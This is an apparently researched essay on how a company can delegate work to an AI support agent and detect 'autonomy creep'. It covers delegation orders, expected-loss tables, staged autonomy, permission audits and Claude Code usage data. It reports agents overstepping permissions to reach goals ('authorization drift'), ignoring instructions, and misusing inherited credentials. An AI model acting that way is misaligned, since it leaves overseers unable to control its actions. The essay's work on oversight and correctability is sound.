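The agent largely has to judge for itself when to ask about facts and preferences, because a fixed rule can't anticipate every ambiguous request. The company can make that judgement easier by writing down what it wants. "Merge two records only if the name, birth date and email address all match, and otherwise ask" leaves much less to infer than "check anything unusual". But an agent can still ignore a written instruction. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the failures in the Reddit posts, the second-largest category.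 Even so, when Mittal and colleagues asked participants how they would prevent a failure from happening again, the most common answer was to change the instructions. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions than people who had experienced it. Those who had experienced it may have found instructions quicker to change, but changing permissions is the better way to prevent a permanent deletion.

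Enforced limits won't stop the agent from merging a mother's record with her daughter's. To test whether it would ask first, the company could plant two pairs of fictional records in the agent's normal queue, one a true duplicate and the other with different birth dates. The agent should merge the first pair and ask about the second. The test must look like ordinary work, because the agent's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does with the tools.

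## Comparing the orders in which functions could be delegated

If the small company reviews everything its support agent does, it could decide what to stop reviewing first based on the stage of the work, whether employees can undo the action, the task, or how well the agent has performed so far.

### Four candidate orders

Delegating by stage gives an agent autonomy over perception first, then planning, then tool execution, and irreversible actions last. This order assumes that an early mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a person can still catch it. The 2014 meta-analysis gives this some support, because people took over less well once automation had chosen the action. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, has a similar sequence, in which an agent starts in a sandbox, then summarises approved information, prepares actions for a person to approve, carries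 out limited actions, and finally runs whole approved workflows. The scheme advises most companies to begin with agents that summarise information or prepare actions.

But execution includes both harmless and dangerous actions. A company that followed the stages strictly would let the agent commit to a plan for merging 300 records before letting it tag a single record.

Ordering by reversibility gives the agent autonomy first over functions, at any stage, whose results employees can undo, on the premise that a company can tolerate mistakes it can reverse. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that deleting a database or sending an external email calls for stricter limits on authority than flagging a database entry or drafting an email.

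However, employees undo only the mistakes they notice. If the agent puts a customer in the wrong category, anyone can correct it with a click, but the customer may get the wrong discount for two years before anyone notices. Tomašev and colleagues list the difficulty of checking a result as a separate characteristic of a task, and an order based on reversibility alone leaves it out.

Delegating by task means giving the agent one narrow job from start to finish, such as changing customers' addresses, and adding wider jobs later. This assumes that employees can learn the usual ways a narrow job goes wrong and can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related rule, "contract-first decomposition", under which a task is handed over only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and is otherwise split into smaller pieces until each piece can be verified that way. An address change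 passes because software can compare the new entry with the customer's message, but "keep customers happy" would have to be split. A narrow job can still be unsafe. Deleting closed accounts is as narrow as changing addresses, and it is easy to verify that a record is gone, but that check doesn't show whether it was the right record to delete.

Functions could be delegated in order of measured reliability, starting with those the agent has performed well under supervision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that agents should gain autonomy through demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. The evidence has the advantage of coming from the agent's own work in the company that uses it, but a good record reveals little about rare mistakes. For example, an agent that gets one deletion in 50 wrong still has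 a 13% chance of completing 100 deletions without an error.

### Ranking by the cost of a saved minute

A simple calculation combines reversibility with reliability and the value of employees' time. When the company stops reviewing a class of action, it saves time but suffers some errors that a reviewer would have caught. The added expected loss per action is

p × q × u × H

where *p* is the agent's error rate, *q* is the share of errors that review would catch, *u* is the chance that nobody undoes an error in time, and *H* is the harm if nobody does. Dividing by *c*, the minutes of review saved per action, gives the loss that the company accepts for each minute it saves. It should free the classes with the lowest figure first.

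All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Class of action | p | q | u | H | c | Added loss per action | Per minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | $50 | 0.5 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| Reversible edits | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.05 | $200 | 0.5 | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| Committing to plans | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | $200 | 5 | $2.40 | $0.48 |
| Permanent deletion | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | $20,000 | 2 | $90 | $45 |

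For every 100 plans, the agent gets ten wrong, and a reviewer would catch four of them. Without review, an average of 1.2 of those four errors would not be corrected in time. Each costs $200, so skipping review costs $240 per 100 plans, or $2.40 per plan. Reviewing a plan takes five minutes, so each minute of reviewer time saved costs $0.48.

On these figures, reversible execution comes before planning, whereas the order by stage puts planning first. The agent makes fewer mistakes in its edits than in its plans, and employees usually repair a wrong edit in time. Because the inputs are guesses, the gap between reading and editing is too small to be meaningful.

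The calculation also suggests where to stop delegating. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a minute of review costs $0.50. At that rate, reviewing the agent's reading and edits costs more than it saves, and reviewing its plans roughly pays for itself. Dropping the review of deletions would cost 90 times what it saves.

The figures measure the value of reviewing an action, not the value of the action itself. If the reviewer caught no errors, letting the agent delete without review would cost $0 a minute, and deletions would move to the top of the list. The review would be pointless, but each deletion would still lose the company $180 on average. Even with the reviewer in the table, who catches half the errors, the expected loss is $90 per deletion. A company with such figures should ask whether its agent needs to delete anything at all.

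### When the ranking changes

Giving an agent autonomy over edits becomes as expensive as giving it autonomy over plans if 40% of wrong edits go uncorrected until too late, instead of 5%. That could happen if a mailing program reads the customer records every hour. Edits also become that expensive if a wrong one costs $1,600 instead of $200, perhaps because the company ships machines to the addresses in its database. "Reversible edits" is therefore too broad a class for some companies, which might let an agent edit tags autonomously long before they let it edit addresses.

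Planning can also be delegated before editing. If the agent got only 1% of its plans wrong, letting it plan autonomously would cost about $0.05 a minute, slightly less than letting it edit autonomously. The cost would fall by the same amount if *u* for plans dropped from 30% to 3%. A company can work towards that by using software to limit the agent's plans to actions that employees can easily reverse, and by checking the results soon afterwards. This helps explain why Claude Code's auto mode can let the agent plan freely while a classifier examines its riskier calls.

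Permanent deletion is much harder to move earlier in the order. Suppose the database holds each deletion for 30 days, and employees notice and cancel 95% of the wrong ones. The cost falls from $45 to $2.50 a minute, which is still five times what the employee's time is worth. Dropping the review would make sense only if employees caught at least 99% of the mistakes during the delay.

### What the calculation leaves out

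Freeing one function changes the cost of freeing the others, because errors pass from one function to the next. The table puts the harm of a misreading at $50, assuming that a person who reviews the plan may still notice it. If the company has also freed planning, the misreading can lead straight to a bad plan. If the misreading is given the harm and *u* of a plan error, the cost of freeing perception rises from $0.04 to $0.24 a minute. Zheng and colleagues limit the spread of errors in their drilling-data system by keeping each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer chains.

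Averages also hide rare catastrophes. A 1% chance of losing $200 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million both have an expected cost of $2, but only the second could close the company. An agent's track record can't easily rule out that kind of loss either, and is most useful where mistakes cost little. With the invented figures, dropping the review of deletions is worthwhile only if the agent gets fewer than one in 9,000 wrong, and the company would have to see about 27,000 correct deletions in a row to be 95% confident of that. For edits, the threshold is one in six, and 17 correct edits in a row would be enough.

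Employees who stop reviewing plans may become worse at catching errors. Suppose that after a year they would catch only 10% of the errors instead of 40%. The cost of leaving plans unreviewed would then appear to fall from $0.48 to $0.12 a minute. A company that recalculated would find its decision to stop reviewing more justified than before, because that decision had made its employees worse reviewers. Bainbridge warned of this loss of skill long before AI agents could manage an inbox.

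The company also has to be able to take back the delegation, which is different from undoing a mistake. If it has reduced the support team from three people to one, withdrawing the agent's permissions leaves one employee with three people's mail. Withdrawing permissions also may not stop work already in progress. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit is cut. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will still place the order. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again just before an action takes effect, so that an order approved under version 41 is rejected if version 42 is now in force. The support agent would need the same check if it had 400 emails waiting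 to go out when an employee withdrew its permission to send them.

The comparison so far omits reviewers' false alarms, which makes review look better than it is. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) counted both false alarms and misses when they used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the agent's good plans, and each rejection causes a $10 delay, dropping the review saves $0.45 per plan. This lowers the net cost of leaving plans unreviewed from $0.48 to $0.39 a minute.

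### Conditions for a correctable order

Because of these gaps, the company should not free a class of action merely because it comes next in the ranking. Some further conditions would help people to stay able to correct the agent:

- Employees have rehearsed the repair. Someone plants a wrong edit, times how long it takes a colleague to notice, and restores the record. The result replaces a guess about *u*.
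- Software restricts the plans that the agent may adopt alone to actions that the company has already freed.
- The company frees one class at a time and then recalculates the cost of the rest.
- No single mistake within the class could cost more than the company can survive, however unlikely the mistake is.
- Employees still handle some cases without the agent, and planted errors show how many a reviewer would catch.
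- Withdrawing the permission also stops queued actions, and enough people are available to take over the work.

Based on the table's figures, the support agent would start by reading the company's own records, then add tags and make edits that employees can undo, and then commit to plans that use only those actions. Emails would come later. Permanent deletion would stay with employees, at least until the database delays deletions and employees have shown they catch nearly all mistakes in time.

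This order is based mainly on reversibility, but the other criteria are still useful. The company could start each step with a single task, such as address changes, and use the agent's record to decide when to add others. The stages also matter because a misreading can affect everything that comes after it.

The rule about plans reverses part of the order by stage. An agent's plan can do no more damage than the actions it leads to, so the company has to decide which actions are safe before it can judge whether to let the agent commit to a plan. The agent can still propose plans from the beginning.

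### Staged autonomy

Several proposals from 2026 set rules for moving an agent from one level of autonomy to the next. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) apply such rules to each skill separately. At first, the agent only observes. It then produces drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews all of them. Later, its work takes effect once a person approves it. Finally, it works alone, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

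From the sandbox stage onwards, promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic way of scoring quality, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises too far or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. It makes sense to require human approval only for promotion, because a mistaken promotion can do much more harm than a mistaken demotion, which usually just adds some reviewing time.

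The weakness is that a correction rate measures *p* × *q*, the errors that reviewers catch, rather than *p* itself. Suppose the agent always gets ten replies in 100 wrong. An attentive reviewer corrects eight of them, but three periods later the same reviewer is bored and corrects only three. The correction rate has fallen from 8% to 3%, so with a limit of 5% the agent meets both tests without having improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean an inattentive reviewer, and recommend periodic checks with planted errors. Their rule would also exclude an agent that never needed a correction, because its rate could not fall.

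In a pilot, Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo tested the part of their system that monitors quality, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. When the prompts moved to new topics, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 out of 1, and it recovered after the system switched to another way of producing answers. They did not test whether promoting agents in stages prevents harm.

*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task at a time. For example, before it may edit code without approval at each step, every claim it makes about its work must be verified or explicitly flagged. The agent automatically loses the level if a later test or evidence from live use pushes a measure past its limit, perhaps after a model upgrade. This safeguard is useful because one model's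 record is weak evidence about its replacement.

An agent's record can also become irrelevant even if the agent hasn't changed. In one of Shajari's examples, evaluators have approved a trading agent for ordinary market conditions, but their evidence no longer applies after a severe disruption. The system could respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring human approval or restricting the agent to recommendations. For the support agent, the equivalent might be a product recall that brings in 2,000 angry messages, when its record comes from handling address changes in quiet weeks. Shajari tested the software in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, where it reduced the agent's authority and rejected outdated actions as intended. In ordinary use, somebody would first have to work out which changes in conditions matter and how to detect them.

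Most of these schemes require more evidence at higher levels. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes this explicit by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. This rule is a design choice and doesn't determine how many more scenarios are enough. The difference between 17 edits and 27,000 deletions suggests that the amount of testing should depend on the possible harm, even for actions at the same level.

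Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a simpler approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), with a gradual rollout, continuous monitoring, and human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every workflow once an organisation uses agents on a large scale. It also recommends regular audits of the reviewers, including how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are especially useful because an employee who approves a long plan in one second can't have read it.

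Returning an agent to a lower level of autonomy should be a normal part of any such scheme. Zheng and colleagues allow an organisation to move an agent from supervised action back to giving advice when conditions change, without reassessing what the agent can do. An organisation that had treated the agent's promotion as a judgement on its ability might hesitate to reverse it, because that ability had not changed.

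### Certified autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working version of the agent and an "autonomy case", which gives arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. They suggest that government agencies, nonprofits such as METR, or companies could act as certifiers.

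A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate might no longer be valid and the developer would have to renew it, though a small change could get a faster review. Certification would help a company that buys an agent but can't test it, and would make it harder for a supplier to add a powerful tool in a routine update.

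But the certificate would describe the user's role, not the harm the agent could do. Two agents might both ask for approval before consequential actions, even though one can only edit records and the other can delete the database. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single click of approval to do so carry similar risks, despite their different levels. A company would still need its own list of actions the agent may take without asking.

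Tomašev and colleagues argue that some tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that formal delegation would take more effort than the task is worth. Letting an agent add tags, for example, should not require an outside audit.

### Whether to divide the work by function

All four orders, and the calculation, depend on dividing the work into parts and deciding who does each. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the idea behind a list in a 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at improvisation and judgement, for example, and machines at speed and repetitive work. Dekker and Woods object that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how people and automation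 can work together, instead of who does what.

This objection is serious because the calculation treats the time saved as fixed. Suppose the company lets the agent make 1,000 edits on its own and expects to save 500 minutes. An employee then spends 200 minutes reading logs and answering customers who want to know why their details changed. The real saving is 300 minutes, and the cost per minute saved rises from $0.06 to $0.10.

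de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a useful approximation. They argue that it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. More detailed models, in their view, tend to apply only to narrow cases, and some need complicated calculations even for simple tasks. But they defend the list as a theory that explains decisions people have already made, not as a guide to making new ones. Their defence is therefore of limited help to a company that has to decide what its agent may do next month.

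The company has to decide who does what, because its permission system requires a setting for every tool, but it can treat each setting as a trial. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocating functions means exploring the trade-offs between alternatives. The company might have employees approve every plan for one month and check a sample of finished work the next. It could then compare what they missed, how they spent their time, and whether they could still do the job when the agent was switched off. These measurements would also replace some of the invented numbers.

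### Whether any order should end in full autonomy

An order of delegation can stop before the agent does everything alone, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it should. The paper defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It distinguishes four lower levels, in which the model has no effect on what the program does next, chooses between fixed paths, chooses which tools to call, or controls a sequence of steps.

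"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) identifies 14 values at stake, including accuracy, privacy and safety, from statements about agents in product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. For each value, it considers how the benefits and risks change as people give up control. It finds that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient but increases the risks to privacy, security and safety. Mistakes can build on one another over many steps. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code may find ways around such limits that the developers didn't foresee.

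Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. An average is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because the harm would have been almost unlimited and nobody could have estimated its probability from experience.

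Their analysis is a reasoned argument. It doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level or show that human control always helps. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. Some information may be so complex that a person's intervention makes the result worse, and an agent in a closed simulation can't affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues discuss more ambitious arguments for full autonomy, including the hope that highly capable AI could help with climate change and hunger, but they reply that people should keep some control over such systems too.

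An agent reaches the highest level only if it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now write and run new programs as part of ordinary work, but one that works inside a sandbox, with actions it can never take and an off-switch it can't disable, is still within constraints that people have set, so it can have a great deal of freedom without being fully autonomous in this sense.

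The company can therefore accept Mitchell and colleagues' argument and still stop approving tags and edits. But the argument does give it a reason to withhold some powers from the agent permanently, however good the agent's record becomes. The support agent should never be able to change its own permissions, erase its logs or disable the off-switch, because employees need these safeguards to correct its other actions.

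## How autonomy grows by small steps and how to detect it

An order of delegation assumes that somebody decides when the agent gets each new freedom, but an agent can also gain freedom without that decision. Suppose that in January, employees approve every email the support agent sends. In March, one of them tires of approving shipping notices and clicks "don't ask again". In May, a colleague connects a browser so that the agent can look up suppliers' prices. In September, a software update changes the default mode for new sessions. By December, the agent sends most emails without approval and fills in forms on other companies' websites, though each step had a sensible reason.

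Autonomy creep is the growth, through small steps that nobody judged as a whole, in what an agent does without a prior human decision. A prior decision here means a decision about the particular action. An email sent under a stored allow rule therefore counts as sent without one, because somebody created the rule but nobody looked at that email.

### Creep, justified extension and drift

An agent's freedom should sometimes grow. A justified extension can end in the same permissions as creep, but it has a recorded decision, evidence and a way to reverse it. For shipping notices, the support manager might write a dated note listing the templates covered, the number of drafts employees changed (four of the last 1,000), and the setting that restores approval. Without this note, an employee who finds the rule a year later can't tell whether the company still needs it, and will probably leave it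 alone.

Creep also differs from an agent exceeding its permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that go beyond a fixed grant while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. In the paper's example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs but also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox. The study tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping.

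In authorisation drift, the agent exceeds a fixed permission, whereas in creep the permission itself grows and the agent may never break a rule. Drift can turn into creep if the employee likes the better-informed email and gives the agent standing access to the mailbox, because the next search will then be within its permissions. Stronger enforcement would stop the first search but not the later ones.

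### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. Engineers had known since 1981 that O-rings could suffer damage in flight, although the design allowed for none. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and each time the engineers studied the damage, they concluded that the risk was acceptable. They then judged new damage partly by what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

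Her account suggests that paperwork does not reliably prevent creep. In her view, managers and engineers largely followed NASA's procedures, including a formal review before every flight, and managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule. They recorded decisions and evidence at each step but stopped comparing the damage with the original expectation that there would be none. The support company could repeat this mistake by properly approving a small extension every month and asking only whether it goes much further than the last one.

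The comparison is imperfect because NASA had a design standard to depart from. Many companies have never written down what their agent may do, so they can't tell how far it has moved.

### How the agent gains more than anyone decided

Any of the routes in the table could give the support agent more freedom than anyone intended.

| Route | What somebody decided | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|
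| Saved allow rule | To stop approving shipping notices | Every email that the same tool can send |
| Habitual approval | Nothing new | In effect, whatever it asks for |
| Inherited credential | To lend it a colleague's login for one export | Everything the colleague can do, until the login expires |
| New tool | To let it read suppliers' websites in a browser | The ability to submit forms on them |
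| Longer run | To give it a bigger job | More actions between one human decision and the next |
| Changed default | To install an update | A starting mode with fewer prompts |

Approval prompts can widen an agent's permissions. When a prompt offers to remember the answer, the user can approve all similar commands while deciding on one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompts for shell commands can also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for the session. A user who approves a plan gets a similar option. Users make these broader choices while thinking about a single command or plan.

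Habitual approval doesn't show up in the settings. It develops when an automated system works well for a long time. One fatal crash in Wang and colleagues' collection involved a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. This could slow the growth of autonomy, but only if users notice the mistakes.

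Through credentials and settings, an agent can inherit permissions for work that nobody meant them to cover, as when Kiro inherited an Amazon engineer's access. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls the general problem "privilege drift", in which a permission granted for one purpose silently broadens to cover another. It found that researchers had built mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them dynamically or let them expire. Agents that start afresh with each task avoid the problem because their permissions reset, while an agent that runs for months keeps its permissions after the reason for granting them has gone.

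People also copy permissions from each other. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups and found that 409 of them (15.4%) either approved a broad range of commands in advance or used a tool package without fixing its version. Someone who copies a setup with pre-approved commands accepts a stranger's decision about what needs approval. If the package version isn't fixed, a later release can change the tool without anyone changing the agent's settings.

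Longer runs increase autonomy even if the permissions stay the same. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Some of this increase follows directly from removing approval prompts, which were themselves interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, described starting an agent at 10 pm and finding three proposed code changes in the morning, after it had run until 5 am. If such an agent makes a mistake at 10:05 pm, it can build on that mistake for almost seven hours before anyone looks.

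### Two readings of the February 2026 usage study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how users give an agent more freedom. It compares new and experienced users among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for the user's approval. Experienced users did so in more than 40% of sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

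Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and experienced users' higher interruption rate suggests that they are still watching.

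The findings could also mean that oversight lapses. The Decoder's summary was that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even they let 91% of turns run without interrupting, and when they do interrupt, the agent has already started acting.

Interventions could even fall while interruptions rise, because refusing a request at an approval prompt is also an intervention. Suppose a new user sees 300 prompts in 100 turns and refuses 7% of them, in line with the 93% approval rate Anthropic reported in March 2026. Those 21 refusals plus five interruptions make 26 interventions. An experienced user on full auto-approval refuses nothing and interrupts nine times. But many of the 21 refusals may have been trivial, so nine well-timed interruptions might still protect the user better.

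The published averages don't show which reading is right. Anthropic counted auto-approval by session and interruptions by turn, so the users who interrupt more aren't necessarily the ones who have stopped approving each action. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and those who trusted it less may have left. A better test would be to plant a harmless but visible mistake in auto-approved sessions and measure how many users interrupt and how quickly.

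Anthropic claims that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that it wasn't due to capability alone. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

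METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, so it gives little reason to let the model do such a task unsupervised. It also measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs, and Anthropic accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The overhang is plausible as a claim about capability, and newer models are more capable still, but it doesn't show whether people would notice and fix the mistakes an agent made with more freedom. If a company treats unused capability as waste, it will always have a reason to extend the agent's autonomy a little further.

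### Allow rules and changed defaults

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reported that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. If these are shares of all active users, about 48% of them had given the agent almost unlimited use of the command line. The figure is about 24% if they are shares of only the users with allow rules.

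Saved rules accounted for only part of the growth in autonomy. About 62% of users had bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

These figures don't show how much of the growth was creep. A developer who runs the agent in a sandbox may have a good reason to allow every Python command. The rising share also means that more people wrote a first rule, not that any one person's list got longer. But few people are likely to have recorded why they clicked "don't ask again", so even the justified rules will be hard to review later.

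A rule can become riskier even if nobody changes it, because the work changes. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. A developer who allowed every command while the agent was fixing bugs on a laptop may still have that rule in place when the agent starts deploying code to customers.

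Changing a default can change the autonomy of many agents at once. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked if they wanted to switch.

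Anthropic justified this extension by announcing the decision, publishing evidence and letting users switch back with a keystroke. A customer company has justified it only if someone there has decided that it suits the company's own work. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, but if an employee dismisses it and carries on, the company has a new level of autonomy that nobody there chose. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the change affects more than approval prompts.

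Auto mode reduces the agent's freedom for some users. It suspends their very broad allow rules and adds an automated reviewer for anyone who had been bypassing all checks. However, the broad rules remain in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An employee who returns to manual approval to be more careful could therefore reactivate a rule that lets every Python command run unchecked.

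A company can accept a new default and still set its own limits. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto switches to a more restrictive mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common such limits are.

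### Tools that read and tools that act

Agents are also gaining more tools that can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Of these, 50.6% were perception tools, which read data; 13.4% were reasoning tools, which analyse data or ideas; and 36.0% were action tools, which change something outside the agent.

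Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. The number of packages that can make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of what agents do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages in the study. These figures count installations, not tool calls, so a browser tool installed once might be used a thousand times or never. They also leave out tools that companies build for private use. Stein notes that downloads may reflect developers' experiments more than companies' everyday use.

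The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package. If the support company installs a browser package only to read suppliers' prices, the package's clicking and typing tools still add to the action share. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how agents spend their time, but a better indication of what they could do. The change could come from deliberate decisions to let agents act, or from people who wanted an agent to read and installed a package that also acts. Stein's data can't distinguish between these causes or show how many of these tools run without approval.

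### Comparing permissions and counting decisions

To detect creep, the support company needs a dated record of what the agent is allowed to do. It should list the agent's tools and their versions, its allow rules, the credentials it can reach and the mode in which it starts. It should also include inactive rules, because switching modes can reactivate them. Each month, an employee compares the current settings with this record and looks for a documented decision behind every difference.

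The comparison has to consider what each setting permits, because a rule that allows every Python command takes up one line in a file, just like a rule that lets the agent add a tag. *Scanning the Harness* also shows that software can misread permissions. After a correction to how its scanner handled one documented exception, some counts changed, even where the scanner and a separate mechanical check had agreed. An employee can settle doubtful cases by having the agent attempt the action on a test account.

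For each class of action, the company can measure the share that ran without a prior human decision, since a list of permissions doesn't show how often the agent uses them. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month: 9,000 reads, 800 edits and 200 emails. At the baseline, all the reads, half the edits and none of the emails run without a prior decision, so the overall share is 94.0%. A few months later, 60 of the 200 emails go out without one. The overall share has risen only to 94.6%, but the share for emails has risen from 0% to 30%.

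The company should track the number of unreviewed actions as well as their share of the total. If the agent makes ten times as many edits and half are still unreviewed, employees have ten times as many unreviewed edits to correct. Counting the actions between human decisions would show whether the agent is doing more without one. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

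### Testing reviewers and credentials

These counts miss habitual approval because they treat every approval as a real decision. If an employee clicks "yes" 300 times without reading, the unreviewed share stays at zero. Users of Claude Code refused 7% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 3% by August, which is a mild reason to suspect habit. Better models could also explain the fall, because a more reliable agent makes fewer requests that deserve refusal. But allow rules remove many routine commands from the prompts, so the remaining requests should be more doubtful, and attentive users should refuse a larger share of them.

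The company gets a clearer answer by planting harmless requests, because it knows which ones an employee should refuse. It could follow the method of Anthropic's study with paid testers and plant, for example, a request to email the customer list to an outside address, set up so that no email is sent if somebody approves it.

A handful of planted requests won't be enough. Suppose attentive employees refuse 80% of them and inattentive employees refuse 50%. If the company plants five a month and investigates whenever employees refuse fewer than four, it will catch 81% of inattentive months but also investigate 26% of attentive ones. If it plants 20 and investigates when employees refuse 12 or fewer, it will catch 87% of inattentive months and investigate only 3% of attentive ones. Employees who see only a few real prompts a week would soon recognise 20 fakes, so a small company would have to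 combine the results of several months. It should also spread the tests over the working day, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

A credential audit covers what the agent could do with passwords and tokens it was never meant to use. The employee searches every folder the agent can read, including those unrelated to its work, and records what each credential permits, who owns it and when it expires. Recording only a credential's purpose isn't enough. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete a database.

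The company can test whether the agent needs a permission by removing it. *Aletheia (2026)* does this with the rules that projects give to coding agents. It runs the same task in two sandboxes, one with all the permissions a rule requests and one with a permission removed. If the agent still completes the task, it didn't need that permission for that task, and the method flags the rule as suspicious. The agent might still need the permission for a job that comes up once a year. But if the company removes it by mistake, the usual result is a refused call and a question to an employee, which does much less harm than leaving a dangerous permission in place.

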